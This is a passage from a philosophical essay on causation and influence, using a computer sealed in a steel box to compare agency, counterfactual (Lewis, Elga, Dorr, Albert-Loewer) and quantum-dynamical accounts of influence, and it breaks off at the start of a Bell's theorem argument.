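If influence depends on what we leave out, why do creatures like us leave out what we do? The philosopher Huw Price looks for the answer in the position of an agent. In 1993, he and Peter Menzies proposed that $A$ causes $B$ if and only if bringing about $A$ would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about $B$. They hoped this would avoid the circularity, because everyone knows from an early age what it is like to achieve one thing by doing another.

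Menzies and Price's theory has trouble with causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between tectonic plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They reply that seismologists can manipulate models that resemble the plates in the essential respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a small model can look right and still mislead, because processes that hardly matter at that scale can dominate in the Earth's crust. A model resembles the plates in the essential respects only if the same causal processes are at work in both, so the theory again relies on the notion of causation it is meant to explain.

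In later work Price asks how we come to think in causal terms. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, quote his description of the causal viewpoint as "a distinctive mix of knowledge, ignorance and practical ability". Price credits Frank Ramsey with the idea that deliberation separates causes from correlations. While the engineer decides what to configure, she treats her decision as open and so disregards whatever links it to its past. The $do$ operator removes the same links by striking out an equation.

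Milburn and Shrapnel try to show that a machine can have this viewpoint. Their *causal agent* occupies a limited region, and a source of low-entropy energy keeps it out of equilibrium with its surroundings. It has sensors, on which the world does work, and actuators, which do work on the world. A memory stores the readings of both, and a learning device finds the correlations between them.

In Milburn and Shrapnel's example, the agent fires particles at a small energy barrier. Slow particles bounce back, while fast ones cross the barrier and warm an absorber on the far side. At first the agent emits both kinds equally often. It records a 1 in its actuator memory when it emits a slow particle and a 1 in its sensor memory when a particle returns. Each return earns a reward, and the agent learns to emit slow particles almost exclusively. An observer who cannot read the memories sees only a source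 that heats the absorber less than before, and can describe this with thermodynamics alone. Milburn and Shrapnel conclude that causal relations hold between the agent's internal records.

That conclusion goes too far. The barrier was already turning back slow particles before the machine recorded anything, and the machine could learn this only because it was already happening. An outside observer who took over the controls would find the same dependence. The model does show that a causal viewpoint requires neither free will nor a human mind. A chip, a battery and some sensors and actuators inside the box could together have one.

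The agent's viewpoint also has a direction, because agents try to change the future and not the past. Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, traces this to entropy. When a stone falls into a quiet pond, waves spread out. If we remove the stone and keep the past as it was, the pond stays quiet. If we remove it but keep the future as it was, including the waves, we need a past in which the water began sending out circular waves with nothing hitting it. The laws of mechanics allow such a past, but nobody has ever seen a pond behave like that.

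This gives us a reason to disregard the altered morning we get by changing the chip at noon and running the equations backwards. In a world that began with low entropy, the choice of what to hold fixed is not arbitrary. Rovelli also describes cases without this direction. A stone with no more energy than the random motion of a water molecule would leave no detectable waves. A frictionless collision, like that of the billiard balls, also lacks a direction, and we call the later velocities the effect only because entropy gives us, the observers, a direction in time.

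In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) defines an agent broadly, as anything whose physical history we ignore in a given description. A meteorite is an agent for someone who studies the surface of the Moon, and a gas heats up in the same way whether a person or the wind compresses it. He also argues that a choice between $N$ alternatives, any of which could have followed from the same large-scale past, creates $\log_2 N$ bits of information and requires a corresponding increase in entropy. For one bit at room temperature, this is roughly $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules of heat. An agent that chooses inside the box therefore warms it a little, though the amount of heat need not indicate which option it chose.

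### Relative, as velocity is

Influence can be relative without being subjective, as velocity is. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, whatever she believes. The universe as a whole has no velocity, because there is nothing outside it to measure from, but the train's speed relative to the track is still a matter of fact. Likewise, Pearl's concession about the whole universe does not make influence within it a matter of opinion.

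In Descartes's example of the hand and eye, the hand's position now affects the light that reaches the eye a moment later, and that light affects where the hand goes next. A single model that attaches times to these events can contain both influences without conflict. The case seems harder because each of Pearl's two ways of dividing the picture highlights a different influence, so the direction of influence appears to depend on the division.

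Velocities also come with a rule for converting from one frame to another, and influence has a similar rule for converting between models, at least in simple cases. Suppose we enlarge the model of the chip and the email to include the technician and her coin. Nobody intervenes in the larger model, where the coin is one more variable. When it lands heads and she sets the chip to sort, the email reads "sorting" with probability 0.5, just as it did after the surgery in the smaller model. The two models give the same probability because the coin is independent of the engineer's plan, as Woodward's fourth condition requires. If the coin were linked to the plan, the probabilities would differ, and the technician's action would not have been an intervention.

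Influence is relative to the variables we choose, the alternatives we compare and what we treat as given. Once we specify these, whether one thing responds to another is a matter of fact. Velocity is also relative, but any steadily moving object can serve as its frame of reference. The choice of variables for a causal model is more restricted, because they must belong to mechanisms that someone could change one at a time.

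Many sets of variables pass that test, and whether the box counts as sealed depends on which set is used. If the only outside variable is the reading of a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree, changing the computation may not change the reading, in which case the choice at noon has no influence outside the box. If the variables include the velocity of every air molecule in the room, the choice has a great deal of influence. If they are precise enough to register the pull of a single electron, no box that anyone could build is sealed.

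## Influence as a difference between possible histories

Pearl's interventions come from outside the model, so there are none when the model covers the whole universe. David Lewis's theory of causation still works there, because it compares the actual history of the world with another that might have happened. On the simplest version, the program's choice at noon influenced a storm if the storm would not have happened had the program chosen factoring. The theory needs a rule for picking the other history, because the many histories in which the program chooses factoring differ in other ways too, including whether the engineer ever sent an email.

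For Lewis, leaving ties aside, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the history most similar to ours among those where A happens. If the laws are deterministic, the complete state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time, and it is hard to say which history is the most similar. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, shows why with two claims that both sound obvious. If you had blinked once more while reading the last sentence, the distant past would have been the same, and the laws of nature would still have held. But the distant past and the laws together entail everything that happened, including that you did not blink that extra time, so the two claims imply that if you had blinked, you would not have blinked.

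The same reasoning gives us "had the computer factored, it would have sorted". To avoid this, we have to let either the laws or the past differ in the other history. The problem would ease if the laws allowed for chance, because an event in the chip could then have turned out differently with the same past and the same laws.

### A small miracle in the chip

In 1979, Lewis chose to let the alternative history break the laws of the actual world. He called an event that breaks such a law a *miracle*. His first priority in judging similarity is to avoid large and varied miracles, and his second is to maximise the region of space and time in which the two histories match perfectly. For the box, this favours a history that is exactly like ours until just before noon, when a few electrons in the chip move in a way our laws forbid. The program then chooses factoring, and everything afterwards obeys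 our laws.

In this history, the engineer's email is unchanged because she sent it before the miracle. The pattern of warmth on the steel is different, and after some time the weather is different too. Nothing has changed in places that light from the chip has not yet reached. The miracle serves much the same purpose as Pearl's surgery.

Lewis left the direction of time out of his rule because he did not want to exclude backward causation by definition. He thought the direction would emerge from the fact that, in our world, histories can diverge after one tiny miracle but can rejoin only after an enormous one. If the program had chosen factoring, the difference would have spread to the steel and the air in the room by 12:05. Making everything match the actual world from then on would seem to require changing all of these at once.

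### The egg that nobody cracked

In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues that a tiny miracle is enough for this as well. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If we run the laws backwards from 8:05, the egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan converge beneath it and throw it up into its shell. This requires very precise coordination among the particles. Only a tiny proportion of the microscopic states that look like the kitchen at 8:05 have a past like this one, and they are scattered among the others in specks and thin strands.

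If we move a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and run the laws backwards again, the disturbance spreads from molecule to molecule and the coordination fails, so the egg stays in the pan. As we go further back in time, it cools and eventually rots. In the usual order of time, a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan long ago, slowly became fresh, warmed up and looked newly fried by 8:05. Gretta never cracked an egg, though she remembers doing so and a neighbour has a video of it. From 8:05 onwards, this history matches ours.

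Lewis had assumed that if Gretta had not cracked the egg, only a huge miracle could have left so many traces of her cracking it in the kitchen. In Elga's history, a lawful but extremely improbable past produces all of these false traces.

Elga's argument applies to many everyday processes that increase entropy, as long as their parts interact strongly. A chip heating a steel box appears to qualify. We could therefore move a few molecules at 12:05 and get a history in which the computer never sorted anything, the morning was bizarre, and everything after 12:05 happened exactly as it actually did. If that history is at least as similar to ours as the one with a miracle before noon, Lewis's rule gives us no reason to say that the sorting influenced the afternoon but not the morning.

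The simplest defence of Lewis is to add the direction of time to the rule by requiring a perfect match before the choice but not after it. Loewer acknowledges this option in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, but he wants to explain the direction rather than stipulate it. The stipulation is good enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a box leaks.

A defender of Lewis can also count the second law of thermodynamics, on which entropy almost never decreases, among the laws that matter for similarity. Elga's history breaks the fundamental laws only once, but it violates the second law in a region that gets larger the further back we look. This reply keeps more of Lewis's original plan. But the second law is statistical, and the fundamental laws permit exceptions to it, so Lewis would have to explain why breaking it counts as a large miracle.

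### Keeping the laws

Dorr objects to the miracles themselves. In his example, Frank has devoted his career to defending a simple deterministic law, which is true. On Lewis's rule, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred, the law would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. Similarly, in the box example, a textbook on the engineer's shelf that states the law would have been wrong if the computer had factored.

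Holding the laws fixed has a similar-sounding consequence. Lavinia has staked her career on the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, entail that there is no glass on her lectern during a certain debate. If someone had put one there, she would have been wrong. Dorr finds this much less strange, because Lavinia's claim was about that particular lectern. A claim about the early universe that rules out a glass of water, stated in the language of physics, would be far too complicated for anyone to entertain, whereas the laws are probably simple enough to appear in textbooks.

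Dorr also uses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Alice is very confident that a certain deterministic law is true. She must affirm or deny it, and she cares only about speaking the truth. She also believes that the distant past would be the same whatever she did. If the law would be true if she affirmed it, then the past and the law together would lead to her affirming it. So if she denied it with the same past, the law would be false and her denial would be correct. Denying the law is therefore at least as good a choice as affirming it. According to *causal decision theory*, which ranks actions by how well things would go if one performed them, she should deny a law that she firmly believes. Rejecting that theory is a way to resist this argument, but not the one about Frank.

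Dorr's own rule keeps the laws and lets the past differ microscopically. Lewis had doubted that two deterministic histories could stay only slightly different for long, because small differences grow. Dorr replies that we can start with a difference small enough to stay small until we need it. Let $F(t,p)$ be the state that an initial state $p$ becomes after time $t$, and let $d$ measure how different two states are. If the laws are continuous, as in our best deterministic theories, then for any length of time $T$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, every initial state $p'$ close enough to $p$ satisfies

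$$d\big(F(t,p'),\,F(t,p)\big) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le T.$$

Suppose a difference doubles every second. A difference of size 1 at noon would have been $2^{-3600}$, or about $10^{-1084}$, at eleven o'clock.

The growth of small differences even helps Dorr, because histories that nearly match until noon can differ widely soon afterwards. For each number on a roulette wheel, there are lawful histories that closely match ours until the spin and in which the ball lands on that number. Small differences can also change which neurons fire, so a person could have decided differently after a past that differed only in tiny details.

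A chip is a harder case, because engineers design chips to ignore small disturbances. Dorr discusses a similar case, in which a large comet hit Washington yesterday afternoon. No comet was actually close enough, so one would have had to follow a different path for weeks or even years, and astronomers would probably have seen it coming. Dorr suggests that we can still hold fixed roughly what happened on Earth, including what the astronomers saw, if unlikely events in the atmosphere or in their brains kept them from noticing the comet. For the box, we can hold fixed roughly what happened outside the steel and suppose that, without breaking any law of nature, a very improbable burst of heat motion flipped a bit in the chip just before noon. The email is then unchanged, but the warmth on the steel is different.

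### Holding the present and the beginning fixed

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer also keep the laws, but they hold less of the past fixed. They start from a puzzle about heat. Nearly all the microscopic states of a half-melted ice cube in warm water lead to more melting. If we use the same reasoning backwards, it is almost certain that the ice cube formed spontaneously out of lukewarm water, which is absurd. Albert and Loewer solve this by assuming that the universe began in a particular large-scale state of very low entropy. They call this assumption the *past hypothesis*, and they treat all the microscopic states compatible with it as equally probable. If $L$ stands for the laws and $PH$ for the past hypothesis, the probability of $B$ given $A$ is

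$$P(B \mid A) = \Pr(B \mid A,\, PH,\, L).$$

To find out what would have happened if the computer had factored, we hold the large-scale state of the world at noon fixed, change the computer's choice, and use this formula to work out what is probable.

The email survives the change because it left records, such as a copy in the engineer's outbox and her colleague's memory of reading it. Loewer reports Albert's explanation of why the world contains records of the past and none of the future. A footprint is evidence that someone walked on a beach only if the sand was soft beforehand, and the low-entropy beginning plays the same role for the universe as a whole. Given the large-scale state at noon, many futures therefore have a substantial probability but far fewer pasts do, and this difference gives the rule its direction in time.

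This rule gives implausible results for events that left no records. According to Dorr, if Atlantis existed but left no large-scale traces, the rule supports the claim "If I had raised my arm, Atlantis would never have existed". Similarly, if the engineer hummed an unusual tune at dawn and nothing recorded it, the rule implies that she probably would not have hummed it if the computer had factored.

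Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, finds that the rule has the same fault when applied to events distant in space. Suppose that a tornado forms next month on a planet several light-years from here. Nothing that happens in the box at noon could reach the planet in time to affect it. But the large-scale state of the planet's atmosphere at noon makes that tornado unlikely, so the rule implies that if the computer had factored, there would probably have been no tornado. This is a serious problem for using the rule to define a sealed system.

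Albert and Loewer could avoid this result by comparing the tornado's probability under each choice. The distant tornado is equally unlikely whether the computer sorts or factors, so by this measure it does not depend on the choice. But Park argues that in a chaotic atmosphere the same is eventually true of tornadoes on Earth, so the comparison would also imply that the storm does not depend on the butterfly.

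### Does the choice reach into the past?

If we hold the laws fixed, the choice at noon seems to affect things that no signal from the box could reach. If the computer had factored, particles would have been in very slightly different places before the Earth formed, so the choice influenced them under the simple counterfactual definition.

The problem also extends to distant places. Dorr's rule requires the two histories to match only approximately, so at noon they can also differ microscopically on a planet several light-years away, and these differences can grow into different weather there. Lewis's rule, with the direction of time added, avoids both results because the two histories match exactly until the miracle, and the miracle's consequences travel no faster than light.

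Dorr replies that dependence is not causation, and that Lewis has to accept this too. Suppose a bomb explodes and a flimsy building collapses. For the building to survive the explosion, someone would have had to move the bomb or reinforce the building some time before. A later miracle could stop the bomb from going off. Lewis prefers the latest small miracle, so his rule implies that if the building had not collapsed, the bomb would not have exploded, even though the collapse did not cause the explosion.

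Requiring the two histories to match exactly until the moment of the event has strange results. Dorr considers a man who was in his kitchen from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. and asks what would have happened if he had started driving at noon. If the histories matched exactly until noon, he would have teleported into his car. More miracles could hide the teleportation, for example by changing a video of the kitchen to show an empty room at 11:59. What the video shows would then depend on whether he set off at noon, even though his staying home at noon did not cause it to show him at 11:59.

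Dorr extends the point to a universe that begins perfectly symmetrical and has laws that keep it that way. If we had acted differently there, our mirror images would have too, and Dorr counts this as another case of dependence without causation. *Can you control the past?*, an essay that discusses identical programs in separate places, uses the word "control" for such dependence.

Dorr's examples are convincing, but they are a problem for the definition this reply was supposed to rescue. If an event can depend on a choice without being influenced by it, influence cannot simply be counterfactual dependence. Requiring the event to lie in the choice's future light cone would exclude the early universe and the distant planet, but that limit comes from relativity, not from comparing histories.

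Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, tries to keep both the laws and the initial conditions of the universe. He interprets counterfactuals as holding fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. This may be what people mean when they discuss their options, but it would be circular as a definition of influence, because we would need to know what the choice influences before we could pick the other history.

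Another reply is that nobody could exploit these differences in the past. If the engineer wanted some ancient particle to have been slightly further to the left, she could not find out which computation would go with that, or check the result. *Backward causation: harder than it looks* reports a similar view from Albert, whose account of causation implies that causes occasionally work backwards, but who holds that we could never verify it. The article argues that his account, combined with common-sense ideas about records, makes backward causation extremely common, and it revises those ideas to avoid this.

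The reply is right about what the engineer can do, but it does not show that the past is independent of the choice. It also applies to the storm that the warm steel may cause next year, because nobody can tell which computation would prevent it. Requiring influence to be exploitable would therefore exclude the storm as well as the ancient particles, so we need some other reason if we want to exclude only the particles.

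### Almost everything later

If we count only the future light cone, Lewis's rule and Dorr's give nearly the same answer. By one o'clock, the light cone of the choice has reached Jupiter, where the gravitational pull of the chip's electrons differs infinitesimally between the two histories. In the air around the box, the differences are larger and keep growing. Park calls a later event *counterfactually sensitive* to an earlier one if many slight changes in how the earlier one happened would have prevented the later one. A tornado can be as sensitive in this way to the warmth of a steel box as to the exact wingbeat of a butterfly a month before.

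Lewis's last version of his theory, from 2000, counts even more things as influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a response to critics who had pointed out that his original theory struggled with backup causes. Suppose that a radio transmitter sends the answer to the sorting problem, and that a second transmitter would have sent the same answer if the first had failed. The receiver would have got the answer either way, so on the simple definition the first transmitter made no difference. The new version also covers how and when events happen. One event influences another if changing the details of the first would have led to large changes in the details of the second. Delaying the first transmission would have delayed the reception, so the first transmitter now counts as an influence. But the details of next year's weather everywhere on Earth also depend on the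 details of what happens in the box, so the new version counts that as influence too.

Whichever computation the program chooses, the Sun will rise tomorrow and Jupiter will stay in its orbit. But these are coarse descriptions, and the exact motions of the Sun and Jupiter differ between the two histories. If any difference counts as an effect, the choice at noon affects nearly everything in its future light cone, however thick the steel is.

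## Influence as dependence between quantum states

If we compare whole histories, the choice at noon affects nearly everything in its future light cone. Quantum theory allows a more precise test, which is whether the reduced state of the air depends on what happens inside the steel. That state contains everything that any measurement on the air could reveal. The test also addresses an earlier worry about the box, because it shows that a chip entangled with the air doesn't affect the air through the entanglement alone, at least as far as any measurement on the air could show.

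### Why entanglement carries no signal

Let A and B be two systems with a joint state $\rho$, entangled or not. The reduced state of B is $\rho_B = \operatorname{Tr}_A[\rho]$, where the *partial trace* $\operatorname{Tr}_A$ averages over A. Anything that someone does to A alone, including a measurement whose result B's holder never learns, changes $\rho$ into $\sum_k K_k \rho K_k^\dagger$. The operators $K_k$ act only on A and satisfy $\sum_k K_k^\dagger K_k = I$, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. B's new state is therefore

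$$\rho'_B = \operatorname{Tr}_A\Big[\sum_k K_k\,\rho\,K_k^\dagger\Big] = \operatorname{Tr}_A\Big[\sum_k K_k^\dagger K_k\,\rho\Big]$$

$$= \operatorname{Tr}_A[\rho] = \rho_B.$$

The first line moves $K_k^\dagger$ from the end of the product to the front, which is valid under a partial trace over A because $K_k^\dagger$ acts only on A.

The *singlet* is an entangled pair whose results are always opposite:

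$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|01\rangle - |10\rangle\big).$$

B's reduced state is half the identity, $I/2$, so any measurement on B gives its two outcomes with equal probability. If someone flips A, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, the pair's state becomes $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(|11\rangle - |00\rangle)$, but B's reduced state is still $I/2$. If someone instead measures whether A is 0 or 1, B ends up as 1 half the time and as 0 half the time, which averages to $I/2$. Measuring A in the incompatible basis $|\pm\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(|0\rangle \pm |1\rangle)$ leaves B in an even mixture of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$, which is also $I/2$.

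The flip changes the joint state of the two particles. The trace distance between the old and new joint states is 1, so someone who holds both particles can tell the states apart with certainty by a single joint measurement. The distance is 0 for B alone, so someone who holds only B cannot detect the flip. Someone who learns the result of a measurement on A can predict the result of the same measurement on B, but the result from A has to reach them by an ordinary signal.

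Suppose at noon the chip is entangled with an air molecule that bounced off the steel a minute earlier and has since drifted across the room. Switching the chip from sorting to factoring does not, by itself, change the statistics of any measurement on that molecule. The air does respond to the warm steel, but through contact after noon, and it would respond even without prior entanglement.

The proof requires the operation to act on A alone. *Relativistic limits on quantum operations* (2021) discusses what can happen when someone acts on both sides. Suppose Alice and Charlie each hold a particle in the state 0, and Bob makes a joint measurement of whether the pair is in the state $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)$. If Alice leaves her particle alone, Charlie finds 1 half the time when he measures his after Bob's measurement. If she flips hers before Bob measures, his measurement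 does not disturb the pair, and Charlie always finds 0. Charlie can therefore learn something about what Alice did. In some arrangements in space and time, this signal would travel faster than light, so Bob's measurement must be physically impossible there. The paper warns against drawing general conclusions from a framework in which each party simply acts on its own part of the world. For now, we assume that the steel divides the world into two such parts.

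### Influence through the dynamics

An isolated quantum system evolves by a unitary operator $U$. Let A be the contents of the box at noon and B everything outside it. Let C be the contents at one o'clock and D everything outside at that time. If A and B start out uncorrelated, the state of the outside at one o'clock is

$$\rho_D = \operatorname{Tr}_C\big[U(\rho_A \otimes \rho_B)\,U^\dagger\big].$$

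A influences D if, for at least one choice of $\rho_B$, changing $\rho_A$ changes $\rho_D$. *Quantum Causal Models* (Barrett, Lorenz and Oreshkov, 2019) builds a quantum version of Pearl's framework on this relation.

The definition also covers the real box, which is entangled with its surroundings from the start. *Causal structure in the presence of sectorial constraints* (Ormrod, Vanrietvelde and Barrett, 2022) proves that the definition is equivalent to five other conditions, one of which deals with entangled starts. If no choice of $\rho_A$ makes a difference to D when A and B begin uncorrelated, then no operation on A makes a difference to D when they begin entangled. This is because we can write any joint state as a weighted sum of uncorrelated ones, if we allow negative weights. Since the evolution is linear, an operation that makes no difference to D for any term makes no difference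 for the sum.

Another of the equivalent conditions uses *commutation*. Two operators commute if their order makes no difference, so that $[M,N] = MN - NM = 0$. Take a quantity $N$ that someone measures outside the box at one o'clock, and let $\tilde N = U^\dagger (I \otimes N)\,U$ be the same quantity expressed in terms of the state at noon. A has no influence on D if and only if

$$[M \otimes I,\; \tilde N] = 0 \quad \text{for every } M \text{ on A and every } N \text{ on D}.$$

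To see why, suppose someone applies a reversible operation $V$ to the chip at noon. The average result of the later measurement changes from $\langle \tilde N \rangle$ to $\langle V^\dagger \tilde N V \rangle$. If $V$ and $\tilde N$ commute, the second expression equals $\langle V^\dagger V \tilde N \rangle$, which is $\langle \tilde N \rangle$.

This definition has no preferred direction in time. Ormrod and colleagues show that A influences D through $U$ exactly when D influences A through the reversed evolution $U^\dagger$. So the definition does not explain why we vary the state at noon and look for changes in the afternoon rather than the morning. We still need thermodynamics or a stipulation to pick the direction.

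Whether one system counts as influencing another also depends on which measurements are possible. Ormrod and colleagues extend the definition to cases where a law of nature permits only some measurements, and find that an influence can disappear when nobody could measure the quantity that carries it. This is like the thermometer that shows only tenths of a degree, except that the limit comes from physics rather than the instrument.

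### Influence in both directions

In *Quantifying Causal Influence in Quantum Mechanics*, Escolà Farràs and Braun (2021) adapt Pearl's interventions in a similar way. An experimenter, Bob, sets the state of his system, which then interacts with Alice's system through a shared environment. Bob influences Alice if the final reduced state of her system depends on the state he set. They require Bob's system to be uncorrelated with everything else at the start. Otherwise, if the two systems were entangled, a measurement by Bob would also collapse Alice's state, which would look like an influence even though no information can pass that way. Whether anyone can prepare a system with exactly no correlations is a separate question about sealing.

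They apply the definition to the *controlled-NOT* (CNOT) gate, a standard operation in quantum computing. It acts on two *qubits*, quantum systems with two basic states, 0 and 1. The gate flips the target qubit if the control qubit is 1 and does nothing if the control is 0, so the control influences the target. With ordinary bits, that would be the only influence, because the gate leaves the control unchanged.

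With qubits, the target influences the control as well. Put the control in the state $|+\rangle$. Flipping the target leaves $|+\rangle$ unchanged but turns $|-\rangle$ into $-|-\rangle$, so the gate gives

$$|+\rangle|+\rangle \;\to\; |+\rangle|+\rangle, \qquad |+\rangle|-\rangle \;\to\; |-\rangle|-\rangle,$$

with the control written first. A measurement on the control now reveals which state the target was in, with a trace distance of 1 between the two cases. Physicists call this *phase kickback*, and quantum algorithms make use of it.

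To compare strengths, Escolà Farràs and Braun measure how quickly the entries of Alice's final state change with the entries of Bob's initial state:

$$I_{B \to A} = \Big\langle \sum_{i,j,h,f} \Big| \frac{\partial \rho'^{A}_{ij}}{\partial \rho^{B}_{hf}} \Big|^2 \Big\rangle.$$

The brackets denote an average over all pure initial states of Alice's system. The result is zero exactly when there is no influence. By this measure, the control of a CNOT gate influences the target more strongly than the target influences the control, which fits the usual picture of the gate. But if we describe both qubits in terms of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ instead of 0 and 1, the control and the target swap roles. Escolà Farràs and Braun argue that the measure need not stay the same under such a change. The largest trace distance that one qubit can produce in the other stays the same, and it is 1 in both directions.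 This maximum seems a better guide to whether one system influences another at all, though the average is easier to calculate.

They also generated 100,000 random unitary operators on three qubits, with one qubit as the environment, and every one of them allowed influence in both directions. Operators that keep two systems from influencing each other exist, but the probability of drawing one at random is zero. Real interactions are mostly weak and act between neighbours, so random operators are not a model of a steel box. Still, the result suggests that exactly zero influence is very rare, and that a useful definition has to treat influence as a matter of degree.

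The influence in these random cases can be very small. For two qubits in an environment with $d$ basic states, the formula in the paper for the average influence reduces to

$$\frac{24\,d}{16\,d^2 - 1}.$$

The average is 0.76 when the environment is one qubit ($d = 2$) and about 0.0015 when it is ten qubits ($d = 1024$). In the larger environment, each of the two qubits still influences the other, but most of its effect is on the environment.

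In a more physical example from the paper, two pairs of *quantum dots* (tiny traps for electrons) interact only through the thermal radiation around them. There is no influence before light could have crossed the gap, and no significant influence until long afterwards. Entanglement between the dots grows almost exactly in step with the influence. In this model, entanglement never appears without influence, though there can be influence without entanglement. Similarly, the box and the air are entangled because they have interacted in the past.

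### A chain of influences can break

Escolà Farràs and Braun show that influence does not always carry through a chain. Even if the chip influences the steel, the steel influences the air and the air influences the weather, the chip may not influence the weather. A chain of three qubits, a sender, a relay and a receiver, can fail in this way. First, a CNOT gate acts with the relay as control and the sender as target, and the sender influences the relay through phase kickback. Then another CNOT gate acts with the relay as control and the receiver as target, so the relay influences the receiver. The sender still has no influence on the receiver, because the kickback changes only the relay's phase, not its probabilities of 0 and 1, and the receiver's state depends on the relay only through those probabilities.

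Outside quantum theory too, one thing can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. Your choice of pen affects the colour of a letter, and the letter affects what someone hears when you read it out over the telephone, but the pen has no effect on what they hear. To find out whether the chip influences next year's weather, we have to trace whether a difference in the chip leads to a difference in the weather. With warm steel and a chaotic atmosphere, it very probably does, because the weather is sensitive to almost any change in the air.

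### Wholes and their parts

Another worry about sealing is that the chip might influence the combined state of the air and the floor without influencing the state of either one. Two entangled particles can hold information that neither holds alone, as in the singlet example, where someone flipped A.

If the evolution is unitary, it cannot. Barrett and colleagues show that a system that influences neither of two outputs does not influence the pair either, even if someone makes joint measurements on both. Ormrod and colleagues call this *atomicity*. The commutation condition makes it easy to prove. Let $M$ belong to the chip, and let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be quantities belonging to the air and the floor at one o'clock, expressed in terms of the state at noon. If $M$ commutes with each of them, then

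$$[M, N_1 N_2] = [M, N_1]\,N_2 + N_1\,[M, N_2] = 0.$$

Every joint quantity of the air and the floor is a sum of such products, so $M$ commutes with all of them. Knowing which of the smallest parts a system influences is therefore enough to know everything it influences.

This works only for an influence of exactly zero, because small influences can add up. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time is at a trace distance of 0.01 from a fair one. For ten thousand tosses, the distance is about 0.68, which is enough to usually tell which coin was tossed. Similarly, a box that barely disturbs any single air molecule could still noticeably disturb the air as a whole.

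Atomicity presupposes a division of the world into parts. Ormrod (2025), in *A causal derivation of the algebraic approach to quantum systems*, tries to derive the parts from influence. He applies the commutation condition to single quantities, so that $M$ influences $N$ if $M$ does not commute with $\tilde N$. This makes sense because an operator such as $M$ can represent a way of changing a system as well as something to measure on it.

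Ormrod next imagines an observer who lets a probe interact with an object and then measures only the probe. A quantity of the object is *accessible* if every way of changing it would influence the probe. When a CNOT gate has the object as control and the probe as target, the observer can find out whether the object is 0 or 1, but cannot find out any quantity incompatible with that one. For Ormrod, a quantum system is any complete list of the quantities that some interaction makes accessible.

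He proves that every such list corresponds to exactly one *von Neumann algebra*, a set of operators that contains all sums and products of its members. Physicists had usually assumed, rather than derived, that algebras represent systems. His result excludes some candidate systems. For example, a qubit has three basic quantities, X, Y and Z, and an observer could know the averages of X and Z without knowing the average of Y. But X and Z do not form a system of their own, because any interaction that gives access to both also gives access to Y.

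So a boundary cannot enclose an arbitrary collection of known quantities. This restriction does not make the surface of the steel the only possible boundary, because the chip alone, the box and the whole building all qualify as systems.

### A message hidden by a random key

The definitions so far look at what the dynamics could do from every possible starting state. In practice the outside world is in one particular state, and that can hide an influence completely. The *one-time pad*, an old method of encryption, shows how. A message bit $M$ and a key bit $K$ go into a device. The device puts out the key, along with $C = M \oplus K$, which is the message flipped whenever the key is 1. With ordinary bits, the possibilities are:

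| Message $M$ | Key $K$ | First output, $K$ | Second output, $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a fair coin decides the key, each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whichever message is sent. The trace distance between the two messages' states is therefore 0 for either output alone, so someone who sees only one output learns nothing about the message. Combining both outputs always reveals the message, so the distance for the pair is 1.

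Yet changing the message $M$ always changes the second output $C$, whatever the key is. Barrett and colleagues use a model with the same equation to separate influence from signalling. In Pearl's notation, $P(C \mid do(M)) = P(C)$, so nobody can signal by varying the message as long as the key stays unknown. But $M$ is still a direct cause of $C$, because the function that determines $C$ depends on it. They give a quantum version with a CNOT gate, in which a coin toss determines whether the target starts as 0 or 1. Only people who know how the coin landed can receive a signal through the gate, because the output looks random to anyone else.

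Atomicity holds for influence but not for signalling. $M$ signals to the two outputs together but to neither individually, whereas it does influence $C$ individually.

Signalling also depends on the key's probabilities, even when the function that links $M$ to $C$ stays the same. If the key is 0 with probability $p$, changing the message changes the state of $C$ by a trace distance of $|2p - 1|$. This distance is 0.2 when $p = 0.6$, and it is 0 only when the key is fair.

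Ormrod and colleagues hold that whether one thing causes another should not depend on what anybody knows, so they define causes through the unitary dynamics rather than signalling. Ormrod and Barrett add in *Quantum influences and event relativity* (2024) that a real link between two systems can be useless to agents who lack some of the relevant facts.

The heat of the steel box is a natural example of this. The atoms of the steel are already jostling at random, and the warmth from the chip adds a tiny pattern to their motion. Someone outside who does not know how the atoms were moving at noon may be unable to recover the pattern, just as someone without the key cannot read the message. The chip influences the air by the definition in terms of dynamics, but it may hardly do so if we count only signalling to that person.

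Each option has a drawback. If we count every influence in the dynamics, we include starting states that will never occur, and almost nothing qualifies as sealed. If we count only signalling, our answer can change when someone outside learns more. A spy who has copied the second output can store it for years and read the message on the day she finds the key. The device did nothing new that day, so it would be odd to say that it had no influence until then.

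### Bell's theorem

So far, the influence in the dynamics has always been at least as great as the signalling. Some philosophers and physicists believe there is also further influence, which passes between entangled particles without showing up in any reduced state. Their case begins with Bell's theorem.

Two particles leave a common source for distant laboratories. In each laboratory, an experimenter chooses between two measurements and gets a result of $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose that the source gives each particle instructions for both measurements, and that nothing done in one laboratory affects the other. Call the instructions $a_0$ and $a_1$ for one particle, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ for the other. Then

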